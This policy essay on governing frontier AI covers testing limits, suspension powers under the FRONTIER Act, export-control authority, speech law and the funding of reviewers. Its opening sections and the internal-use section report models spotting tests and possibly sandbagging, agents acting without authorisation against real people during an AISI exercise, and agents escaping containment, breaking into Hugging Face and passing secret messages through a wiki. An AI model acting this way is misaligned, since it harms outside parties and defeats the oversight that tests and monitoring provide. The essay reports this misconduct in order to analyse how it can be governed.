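Some models behave differently when their situation looks like a test. AISI asked the two Claude models that had refused safety research to tell test scenarios from real use, and found that both could. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment. A model might behave well because it is being tested, or deliberately do badly so that its abilities look less dangerous.

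METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misconduct somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had noticed it and reported it to METR, which suggests that the company would notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because training could have taught the model to avoid detection. This complicates any law that sets a pass mark, since a clean result could mean either that the model behaves well or that it has learned to hide misconduct. METR thinks reviewers can't tell which is true from ordinary pre-release testing and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

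Tests can also cause harm. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times on seven models. The models had open internet access, and the developers' misuse filters were off. In 10 of the runs, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. One tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. It stopped the tests within about an hour of a security alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. A week later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testers had reported that its models went beyond the intended limits of their tests.

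A mistake in the instructions for some of AISI's runs made the task appear impossible by legitimate means, which may have pushed the agents towards illegitimate ones. Agents in other runs misbehaved even though they had what they needed. Even if all 122 runs had gone well, AISI could have ruled out only failure rates above about 2.4%.

AISI plans to monitor such tests as they happen and to require a reason for each grant of internet access. But if testers cut a model off from the internet, they can't see everything a real attacker could do with it, and the model may recognise the test more easily. A law that requires testing should probably also set containment rules for testers. AISI has asked METR to review the incident independently, which is a good precedent for public bodies that would otherwise investigate themselves.

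### When the model changes after review

A developer often keeps training a model while outsiders test it. According to the commentary *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, AISI found a substantial gap in ability between the early version of Claude Mythos Preview it first reviewed and the final one. An accurate review of the early version could still have misled anyone deciding about the release.

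A developer can also change the product without changing the model's weights, by connecting the model to new tools, relaxing a filter or altering its standing instructions. Each of these can make misuse easier. Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to specify the model version, the safety settings, how customers get access and which changes would require another review. They concede that nobody has agreed how large a change in ability should require one.

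Developers already rely on comparisons with earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues in part that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had assessed. This saves work, but after several such comparisons, the latest model may have little in common with the one reviewers examined closely.

A workable rule might require a new review after substantial further training, the addition of a major new tool or any weakening of a safeguard, and let automated tests cover smaller updates. A digital fingerprint of the weights would reveal that a developer had changed them, but not whether the change mattered. The rule should let developers release urgent security fixes immediately and have them checked afterwards, because waiting would leave known vulnerabilities unfixed.

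None of this works for an open-weight release, because anyone can modify a downloaded copy without telling the reviewer. The reviewer therefore has to find out before release what the model could do after someone trains it further and removes its safeguards.

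## Powers to delay, restrict or withdraw a model

When a reviewer finds that a model could help someone make a weapon, somebody still has to block or withdraw it. CAISI and AISI can only try to persuade the developer. A legislature could give officials stronger powers, but each power depends on conditions that a dangerous model may not meet.

### Eight powers and what they depend on

| Power, from weakest to strongest | What officials can do | What they need for it to work |
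|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Make the developer hand over test results, records or the model itself | A legal right of access, and staff who understand what they receive |
| Publish findings | Tell customers, investors and other governments what a review found | Freedom from the developer's redactions, and customers who can go elsewhere |
| Fine | Charge the developer for breaking a rule | A clear rule, and an amount that is large compared with the profit |
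| Attach conditions | Allow release only with a stronger filter, say, or to certain customers | A developer able to carry out the conditions, and checks after release |
| Suspend temporarily | Stop a model for days or weeks while they establish the facts | Speed, a standard of evidence, and a way for the developer to reply |
| Refuse release | Keep a finished model off the market | A law that makes developers wait, or at least give notice |
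| Recall | Withdraw a model that people already use | A developer that still controls every copy |
| Prosecute | Seek prison sentences for people who defy an order | Proof of intent, and defendants whom the courts can reach |

This order is only rough, since a large fine could hurt a small developer more than a week's suspension would hurt a big one. The weaker powers also depend on the stronger ones, because a developer that may release its model anyway can take its time answering officials' questions. A drug company that did the same would delay its own approval.

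The power to ban a model is risky without the weaker power to examine it, because officials then have to rely on what other people report. When the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in June 2026, the two sides disagreed about what the reported jailbreak did. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks said it made a cyber weapon usable, while Anthropic said it had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that other public models could also find.

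A condition can also turn into a suspension, as that directive did because Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality.

Fines deter developers only if they are large enough. The FRONTIER Act would fine a large developer $10,000 a day for operating without a current disclosure statement. That is $3.65 million a year, or about 0.4% of the $1 billion that a developer must have spent on AI over three years before the duty applies. Prison is harder to treat as a business expense. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence would send developers who ignore it to prison for 20 years, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

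### A model goes through section 8

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a catastrophic risk that is present or impending. The power would cover every developer that has trained a frontier model, including those too small to need an IVO.

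Suppose a very large developer is selling a model, and its IVO concludes that a new jailbreak gives customers effective help with a biological weapon. Most adverse findings would go into the IVO's next report, but because this one involves an imminent catastrophic risk, the IVO must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The bill does not require the Secretary to act and sets no deadline for a response, so the model stays on sale until the Secretary decides otherwise.

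The Secretary would normally have to warn the developer first, hear its side and give it a chance to fix the problem. If the danger were too urgent for these steps, the Secretary could skip them by explaining why in writing. A provisional order would require only a preliminary judgement that the risk exists, and would take effect as soon as the developer received it.

Suppose that happens on 8 March. The order must describe the danger, the conditions for lifting it and any fix that would remove the risk. Instead of shutting the model down completely, the Secretary could restrict particular users, purposes or means of access, or allow the model only with specified safeguards. For example, hospitals might keep using it while the developer stopped opening new accounts.

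The developer has 10 days, until 18 March, to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request, so by 17 April if the developer waits until the last day. The Secretary may choose the hearing officer, so the hearing is not very independent. But the developer can see all the information behind the order, and the Secretary must show that the order is supported by "adequate evidence", which the bill does not define.

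The provisional order lapses on 22 April, 45 days after it began. It would lapse sooner if the developer asked for a hearing early, because it ends seven days after the hearing decision. The Secretary cannot issue a final order while a request for a hearing is still undecided, and cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts. If the decision is late, the developer can put the model back on sale. The deadline stops officials from leaving a developer waiting indefinitely, but an understaffed department could lose a well-founded case by missing it, much as the EPA could under the old chemicals law.

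If the Secretary rejects the developer's case on 17 April, the Secretary has five days left to make a full written finding and issue a final order. An order issued on 20 April would last 90 days, until 19 July. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but every renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. The developer can ask the Secretary to lift the order, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer. If the danger has gone, the Secretary must lift the order.

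The written finding must include a technical assessment only if the Secretary has already published methods for making one. Unfortunately, this gives the Secretary an incentive not to publish methods, since doing so would mean having more to prove.

#### Courts, publicity and penalties

Once an order is final, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington. The court must set a schedule within 10 days, but the order stays in force unless the judge suspends it. The judge can overturn an order that is arbitrary or unlawful, a standard that usually favours the government.

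Courts may not review a provisional order before the final one, except on a claim that section 8 or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. An episode as short as Anthropic's 19 days offline could therefore end before a judge was allowed to examine the evidence. It is unclear whether the exception would cover a claim that the Secretary used a particular order to punish a company for its speech. Anthropic used that kind of argument to win its case over the Defense Department's "supply chain risk" label.

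The Secretary must publish final orders, with redactions, but not provisional ones. Committees in both chambers of Congress would receive both kinds within three days. This is much better than the secrecy around the June directive, but customers would still have to rely on the developer's account for the first few weeks.

A company that violates an order faces a penalty of up to $10 million a day. The smallest company that must retain an IVO has average revenue of about $4.6 million a day, so it could not afford to ignore an order for long. For a company earning $50 billion a year, the maximum penalty would be about 7% of revenue, and some executives might consider paying it. However, anyone who wilfully violates an order, or directs someone else to, also faces a criminal penalty of up to ten years in prison.

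### The government's only route

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. No other statute would authorise such action unless it expressly referred to section 8. An order issued any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could ask a court to block it. An export-control letter like the one Anthropic received would therefore be unenforceable if it rested on that ground.

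Whether the clause applies depends on the government's reason for acting. If the Secretary restricted a model over foreign espionage, or over a cyberattack likely to do $500 million in damage, the clause would not obviously apply. To invoke it, the developer would have to persuade a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real motive. Officials would therefore have more freedom to use other laws against a moderate danger than against a catastrophic one.

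It would also do little about informal pressure. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 because the government asked, and a company that has agreed to a request is unlikely to sue over it. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* suggests that large developers may gain more from influencing how officials use their discretion than from comprehensive rules.

### How much danger is enough

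In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the bill would let the government block a model in narrow circumstances. Rijo (2026) wrote in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* that the bill's computing threshold and revenue test match those in the framework Anthropic published in June.

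| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Timing | Present or impending | Foreseeable and imminent |
| Possible causes | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model without human oversight; loss of control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control |
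| Who issues the order | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Length of an order | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | 45 days |

Anthropic's draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act and California's rules because it covers fewer causes of harm, leaving out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. TechSpot instead mocked the idea that a model could do $999 million in damage and kill 49 people without meeting the draft's thresholds, but the FRONTIER Act and California use the same figures.

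The biggest difference is the judge's role. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the outside evaluators. It would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model unrestricted. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, so Hashim thinks it could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today.

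Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part of its draft bill that overrides state law. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft left out some things the company wanted, partly because Amodei's newest ideas were not yet ready to become legislation. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that offering lawmakers such a weak starting point as late as September was a bad sign.

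There is a case for making it hard to block a model. After the June directive, Anthropic had reason to fear arbitrary orders, and a president can pressure a Commerce Secretary more easily than a judge. Judges can also act within a day in an emergency. But they don't have staff who test AI models, and a judge who gives no weight to experts may hesitate when the evidence is technical and the company is losing millions of dollars a day. A better arrangement might let the Secretary stop a model for about a week, then require a judge's approval to extend the block. The judge would be instructed to weigh the harm on both sides.

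The high threshold in either bill also leaves many harms uncovered. The FRONTIER Act counts single incidents, so if a model helped a thousand criminals do $5 million of damage each, none of the attacks would qualify, even though the total would be $5 billion. Emotional dependence on a chatbot builds up too slowly to be an incident. A danger likely to arrive next year may not count as imminent. Other laws cover some of these harms, and Anthropic's draft would leave state child-safety and civil-rights laws in place. In September, Senate negotiators discussed a different approach, combining a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care for AI companies (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A duty of care could make a company answer for smaller harms without giving officials a reason to shut down its model.

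### Whether existing statutes allow a block

Congress has passed neither bill, so for now officials must rely on older laws for authority. In June they used export controls, which had never before restricted access to an AI model.

Supporters of that authority can point to export rules, which Tech Policy Press notes have long covered software, source code and electronic transmissions as well as physical goods. The rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible, and clearest for a model's weights. Some of a model's answers might also be covered if they contained information needed to develop controlled items such as hacking tools. The government could also argue that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training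 another model on the answers.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues against treating access to the model as an export, because customers receive answers but never see the weights or the code. The Commerce Department's rules distinguish potential access to technology from its release. They also exclude machine-readable software from the rule about foreigners inside the country, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. The department's letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the restriction to foreigners from all countries.

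The second argument seems stronger for a model that customers use over the internet. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not clearly cover it. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported that one customer had asked a court to overturn the directive, arguing that it exceeded the statute. Even if the government won, it would not gain a general power to block models, because export law gives officials no grounds to stop an American citizen from using one.

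Requiring approval of every frontier model would take a new law. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, base this conclusion partly on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims power over a matter of great economic and political importance. The Center for American Progress and the R Street Institute, which usually disagree about regulation, both object that the administration took control of releases without going through Congress. But Congress is slow. By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

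### Whether approval restricts speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which block speech before it happens. When the Center for AI Policy proposed an AI licensing bill in 2024, Will Duffield of the libertarian Cato Institute called it "abjectly unconstitutional" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *RTFB*).

The best precedent for Duffield's view, though not a binding one, is a case from the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, but the government treated encryption as a weapon and required an export licence. A district court agreed with him that software could be speech and that the licensing rule restrained it. An appeals panel also ruled for him, but its reasoning covered only source code, which programmers read, and not the version that only machines use.

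Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. This seems right, since people don't read weights to learn what their author thinks. But it is not certain, because in 2001 another federal appeals court treated even machine-readable code as speech, though it let the government restrict a program based on what the program did.

Mark and Scher expect courts to permit mandatory approval of models, even if the weights are speech, as long as the procedure protects developers. The Supreme Court described such protections in a 1965 case about film censorship. The censor had to carry the burden of proof and go to court promptly, and could hold up a film only briefly before a judge ruled. The feature that makes Anthropic's draft weak as a safety measure would help it meet these conditions and survive a legal challenge. Section 8 would meet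 them less easily because it keeps most disputes away from judges for up to 45 days.

The legal outcome would also depend on what officials examined. A law that had them check whether a model could break into computers would be fairly easy to defend, but one that had them judge a chatbot's political answers, as China's does, would probably fail. An order that stopped researchers from publishing papers would face a stricter test than one that stopped a product. Mark and Scher say the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

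### Open weights: acting before release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, most of these powers are useless against the copies. Section 8 would extend an order to modified versions of a model, and to later models trained largely on its outputs. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who know about the order and act together with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them. Export law would not help much either, because it exempts software that is already widely disseminated.

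Officials therefore have to act before release, so they need to know when one is coming. The FRONTIER Act treats publishing the weights of an existing model as a substantial modification, which requires a new safety report, but the developer may publish the report and the weights at the same time. Requiring 30 days' notice would delay harmless models by a month. That seems acceptable for the most capable models, because nobody can correct a mistake after the weights are published.

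The word "imminent" is also a problem here. Suppose a skilled group would need six months to remove a model's safeguards and train it to design pathogens. On the day of release, the developer could argue that no catastrophe was imminent, even though an order issued any later could do little good. Congress could fix this by letting the Secretary stop any release that would put a catastrophic risk beyond control, however long the harm might take to occur.

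The free-speech objection is also strongest for open weights, because posting a file online for everyone looks more like publishing than running a paid service does. The government's best reply is that it has no opportunity to act after release. Neither argument affects a company such as Z.ai, which can publish from China regardless of what an American court decides.

### Internal use: harm without a release

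A power to stop sales does not prevent harm from a model that only its developer is using. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes several incidents in which unreleased models escaped from their test environments and attacked outside systems. In one, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later admitted that its agents had also used a German wiki as a secret message board and entered a nonpublic Australian government health portal.

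Section 8 covers internal use, but officials could have used it against those agents only if they believed the agents were about to cause what the bill defines as a catastrophe. After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed to add rules on containing models to the bill (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Such rules could require safe test environments from the start, so officials would not have to wait until a catastrophe was imminent.

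Officials also need to know what is happening inside the company. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would normally send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. All frontier developers would have to report a loss of control within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. The quarterly summary could easily arrive too late, and the 72-hour rule works only if the developer notices the problem.

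Checking that a company has obeyed an order is harder as well. Customers notice immediately when a public service goes offline, but outsiders cannot see whether a model is still running on its developer's own servers. Inspectors would need logs and staff interviews, or unannounced visits if they suspected cheating.

A complete ban on internal use could delay the repair, since engineers may have to run a model to learn why it misbehaved. Rozenshtein warned that export controls on weights might shut out some of the foreign researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problems that worried the government. Section 8 would let the Secretary issue a narrower order, such as one that allows a named team to study the model on computers without internet access but forbids the company to use it to write code or train its successor.

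## Who pays for review, and what payment does to findings

The testers who examine a developer's model and the inspectors who check whether the developer is obeying an order all have to be paid. The money could come from taxes, from fees that developers pay to a public agency, from the developer under review, or from a levy on all developers that a neutral body divides among reviewers. Each source gives someone a way to punish reviewers for an unwelcome finding.

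| Source of money | Who can put pressure on the reviewer | How |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | Ministers and legislators | Cut the budget after a finding they dislike, or never provide enough |
| User fees paid to an agency | The industry as a group | Bargain over deadlines and priorities when the fees come up for renewal |
| Direct payment | The company under review | Hire somebody more lenient next time |
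| Pooled levy | The body that runs the pool, and the largest contributors | Pick undemanding reviewers, or lobby to shrink the levy |

Private auditors almost everywhere work for the companies they audit. The best evidence against this arrangement comes from factories in western India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its dirtier factories to have a yearly pollution audit. The factory hires an auditor, who visits three times, takes samples and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off anyone who filed false readings, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples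 they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 plants, which they ran with the regulator. At random, they left 240 plants to choose and pay their own auditors as before. For the other 233 they made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, which they had raised for the study.
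- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the college staff also took readings at some of the plants that had chosen their own auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were just under the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

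The four changes cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Many firms worked in both groups, and the same firm reported more pollution when it had been assigned to a plant than when the plant had hired it, so the improvement did not come simply from honest firms replacing dishonest ones. Auditors in the reformed group still reported too many readings just under the limit.

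About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower in the reformed group than in the comparison group. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that difference, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Water pollution fell, but the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the improvement, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator behaved. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

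### How much of this applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much the central fund achieved alone. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but they had not randomised its timing. They also argue that the parts depend on each other, because without random assignment an auditor still gains from a reputation for leniency, and without repeat readings a plant can still pay the auditor on the side. An AI law that copied only the central fund might therefore achieve much less.

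The repeat readings would also be hard to copy. A second team can measure the same chimney with the same instrument and compare the result with a legal limit, but two competent teams testing an AI model may honestly disagree about what it can do, because the result depends on their skill and the tools they give it. A bonus for matching the second team could then punish a reviewer who found a danger that the second team missed. Repeating tests is still worthwhile, but an AI scheme should probably reward reviewers for complete records and reproducible tests rather than for agreement.

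Gujarat had 34 audit firms in the second year of the experiment, whereas an AI scheme might start with three. With so few, random assignment does little to stop a reviewer from expecting to review the same developer again. Reviewers also need months to understand a developer's systems, so reassigning them every year would waste much of what they had learned. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated work such as financial audits, and the same reasoning applies to AI review.

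AI reviewers may also be far more honest than Gujarat's auditors were. Nothing suggests that they invent results, as many of those auditors did, so a reform would have less to correct. But the experiment undermines the idea that revocable government licences are enough to keep reviewers honest. Gujarat had such licences, along with compulsory rotation, and its auditors still wrote what their clients wanted. The experiment also suggests that better reports change a company's behaviour mainly when somebody acts on them.

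### What drug companies bought with their fees

In the late 1980s a new drug often waited more than two years for the FDA's decision, and the agency said it lacked the staff to go faster. Drug companies had resisted paying for review because they expected Congress to use the fees to replace tax funding. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 therefore let the FDA collect fees only if Congress kept up its own funding. In return, the FDA agreed that by 1997 it would decide on 90% of standard applications within 12 months.

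The FDA charged about $4.7 million to review a drug application with clinical data in fiscal year 2026, and companies also pay an annual fee for each drug they sell. Fees now fund a little under half of the agency's budget and about two-thirds of its spending on human drugs.

The FDA earns almost no extra money by approving a drug. A company owes the application fee whatever the agency decides, and the law determines the total fee revenue, which the FDA sets individual fees to reach. A company that dislikes its reviewer also can't take its application to another US regulator.

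Drug companies influence the FDA mostly when the law authorizing their fees comes up for renewal, every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates its targets with the companies and meets separately with patient and consumer groups. Until 2002, the fees could fund only work leading up to a decision, not the monitoring of drugs already on sale. Companies were paying for faster decisions, so the FDA's capacity to make them grew before its capacity for monitoring.

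Congress's auditors found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. They also found that the FDA had withdrawn a larger share of drugs for safety reasons since the fees began, but the size of the increase depended on which years they compared. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that quicker access had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while at most about 56,000 were lost to drugs that later proved unsafe. In a 2002 government survey, 18% of the FDA reviewers who replied said they had felt pressure to approve a drug despite their reservations.

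None of this isolates the effect of who pays. Congress could have set the same deadlines for an FDA funded by taxes, so the higher rate of safety problems among drugs approved near a deadline is not evidence against fees. The fees probably did more good than harm, but an agency that takes them becomes dependent on them. The current fees expire at the end of September 2027, and the FDA must send Congress its recommendations for the next five years by 15 January. Last time, President Biden signed the renewal on the day the fees were due to expire. An AI agency funded by fees would be more dependent than the FDA, because it might have six large payers instead of hundreds.

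### What a tax-funded reviewer costs

CAISI charges developers nothing, and its $15 million budget was less secure than it looked. That figure, from a May 2026 costing by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, combines $10 million of ordinary funding for the fiscal year with half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. The loan covered a period that ended in September. The ordinary funding could also have been lower, because Congress told the standards institute NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement but only "up to" $10 million on CAISI's part of the work, according to Federal Budget IQ.

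The administration requested $28 million for CAISI for fiscal year 2027. Budget slides from NIST (2026) show that the same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $844 million to $729 million. These are the laboratories from which IFP suggests moving money to CAISI if Congress does not provide more.

Sexton's figure of at least $100 million has support from both parties. Sexton notes that the America First Policy Institute, which is close to President Trump, and the original draft of the Great American AI Act both called for the same amount. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger version of CAISI, called "CAISI+", with its own high-security computing facilities.

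| Budget | Per year | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal year 2026 | $15 million | Testing by agreement |
| IFP's "limited" CAISI | $26 million | Basic tests of new American and foreign models |
| Administration's request for 2027 | $28 million | Expanded work at CAISI |
| IFP's "equipped" CAISI | $84 million | Everything the administration's 2025 AI plan asks of it |
| Sexton's proposal | At least $100 million | Safety procedures for frontier developers, as well as testing or supervising private reviewers |
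| CAISI+ | $67–155 million | Advanced tests for catastrophic risks, after $155–275 million in set-up costs |

IFP's $84 million includes $24.6 million to develop tests and standards, and $13.7 million to run tests and follow developments in AI. IFP estimates that each specialist costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads, so those two sums would pay for roughly 110 people. IFP adds only 8% of staff and overhead costs for computing power. That seems low for an agency that tests models on long tasks, and CAISI+ would clearly spend much more on it.

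None of these figures is an estimate of what an approval system would cost. IFP's costing covers hackathons, research on Chinese AI and work on international standards, but not hearing developers' appeals, defending refusals in court or supervising IVOs. A body with those last three duties could easily need more than $100 million, although it could drop some of CAISI's other work.

Britain's AISI has had about £66 million a year (roughly $90 million), so IFP's larger budget would put CAISI roughly level with it. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain as a share of the government budget. That looks too high, because AISI's budget is about 0.005% of all British public spending, and the same share of US federal spending would be around $350 million. The figure depends on which British spending one counts, but CAISI is far behind on either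 calculation.

Funding review through taxes keeps developers' money away from the reviewer, as long as developers can't contribute another way. IFP suggests a non-profit foundation through which industry and charities could support NIST, including fellowships for CAISI's staff. This would be harmless for most of NIST's work, but at CAISI it would let companies help pay the people who test their models. Congress should therefore exclude contributions from any developer under review.

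### Payment under the FRONTIER Act

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers directly pay both of their private reviewers, the annual auditor and the IVO. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives prohibits a developer from making an auditor's pay depend on the results, and prohibits developers and auditors from having a financial interest in each other. Section 5, which governs IVOs, contains neither rule. It leaves conflicts of interest and disclosure of funding to regulations that the Under Secretary of Commerce would write within 180 days.

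This seems backwards, since the IVO has the harder job. The regulations could fix it, but even a strict ban on payment by results would not remove the pressure that Gujarat's auditors faced, because a client could still hire another auditor the next year. The bill sets no minimum length for an IVO's contract and does not stop a developer from replacing a critical IVO. Sexton warns that IVOs could become rubber stamps if Congress designs the system badly.

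The bill provides no dedicated funding for the government to supervise IVOs, according to the section-by-section ​account in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which covers all nine sections. Large developers would pay a registration fee, but it would cover only the cost of running the register. An agency with too little money would find it hard to notice that an IVO had become lenient.

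Developers can also pay reviewers in kind. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) notes that METR receives computing credits from AI companies it works with. Credits are less worrying than a fee that depends on the result, but a small non-profit may find them hard to replace. Hatheway proposes funding independent research institutes with both government money and philanthropy. That would reduce their dependence on any one source, though donors can lose interest and have their own priorities.

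### A levy with six payers

Congress could keep private IVOs and change only how they get their work and their money. Developers would pay into a fund, and an independent board would assign each of them an IVO. Company auditing is a partial precedent. A levy on listed companies funds most of the work of the board that inspects auditors, but the companies still hire their own auditors.

If the six companies that signed the September accord split an annual levy of $100 million equally, each would pay about $17 million. A developer covered by section 5 has spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, so its share would be at most about 0.5% of its average annual AI spending. A levy based on revenue would be fairer to the smaller companies, but one or two developers might then supply most of the money and expect the board to listen to them.

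Six companies can also coordinate their lobbying far more easily than hundreds of drug makers. The law could limit this by setting total fees for several years at a time and charging developers whether or not they release a model. The board might assign each developer an IVO for three years, allow removal only for misconduct or poor work, and pay a second team to repeat a random sample of the IVO's tests. Random assignment could give a developer an IVO with no biologists, but the bill already lets IVOs subcontract specialised work.

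The board would still need protection from politicians. If the Under Secretary ran the fund, the Commerce Department could give a critical IVO less work without revoking its licence, and it would not have to explain why.

A levy also reaches only companies that a government can tax. Z.ai, which publishes its models from China, would not contribute, so taxpayers would still pay for work such as CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2.

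## Funding and access for groups with few resources

A basic review could cost $500,000, which is within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate. That would be 5% of the budget of a start-up that spends $10 million a year. Academics who want to check a company's safety claims usually can't see the model before release. The people a model might harm seldom have expert help, and most governments have no institute that could test it. Regulators of medicines, chemicals and electricity have tried to help similar groups for decades, with mixed results.

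### Small developers

Many regulators charge small companies less. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* page lists three grounds for waiving a fee: protecting public health, removing a significant barrier to innovation, and a small business's first application. The FDA counts a business as small if it and its affiliates have fewer than 500 employees, and charges it the full fee from its second application. The device fees below come from RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*, and the chemical fees from the EU's consolidated fee rules (European Commission, 2025).

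| Fee | Standard | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| US drug application with clinical data, fiscal year 2027 | $4,600,753 | Nothing for the first one |
| US medical device, full application, fiscal year 2027 | $636,732 | $159,183 |
| EU registration of a chemical, over 1,000 tonnes a year | €40,270 | €1,685 (fewer than ten staff) |
| EU authorisation of a hazardous chemical, base fee | €64,650 | €5,410 (fewer than ten staff) |

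In fiscal year 2025, the FDA waived small businesses' fees for the equivalent of 10 full drug applications, while companies paid for 68, according to its *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. These waivers were worth about $43 million. Waivers do not change the total that the FDA collects, according to its *Guidance For User Fee Waivers* (2011), so other companies make up the difference. A levy on large AI developers could work the same way. Basic reviews for 20 small developers would cost $6–12 million a year, or $1–2 million each if six large companies split the cost.

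Spending on computing power would be a better measure of an AI company's size than its number of employees. The start-up Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion in 2024, when it had about ten employees.

Any measure of a company's size needs checking. Companies registering chemicals in the EU have declared their own size, and the European Chemicals Agency has checked afterwards. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2067* (2025) describes these checks as labour-intensive, often requiring several exchanges with each company. From February 2027, a company must apply for small-firm status at least two months before it files, and the agency's decision will normally last three years. That would be far too long in AI, where a start-up can become a frontier developer in less time.

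The European Medicines Agency (EMA) helps small firms prepare and pay for their applications. EMA's *Financial advantages of SME status* lists a 90% discount on scientific advice, which firms can use to find out what evidence the agency will want. A small firm also does not pay the application fee until the outcome is known, and EMA may waive the fee if the firm took its advice into account and the application still failed. To prevent abuse, EMA does not give the advice discount to a small firm applying under a contract with a bigger one, according to its *Fees for human medicines*.

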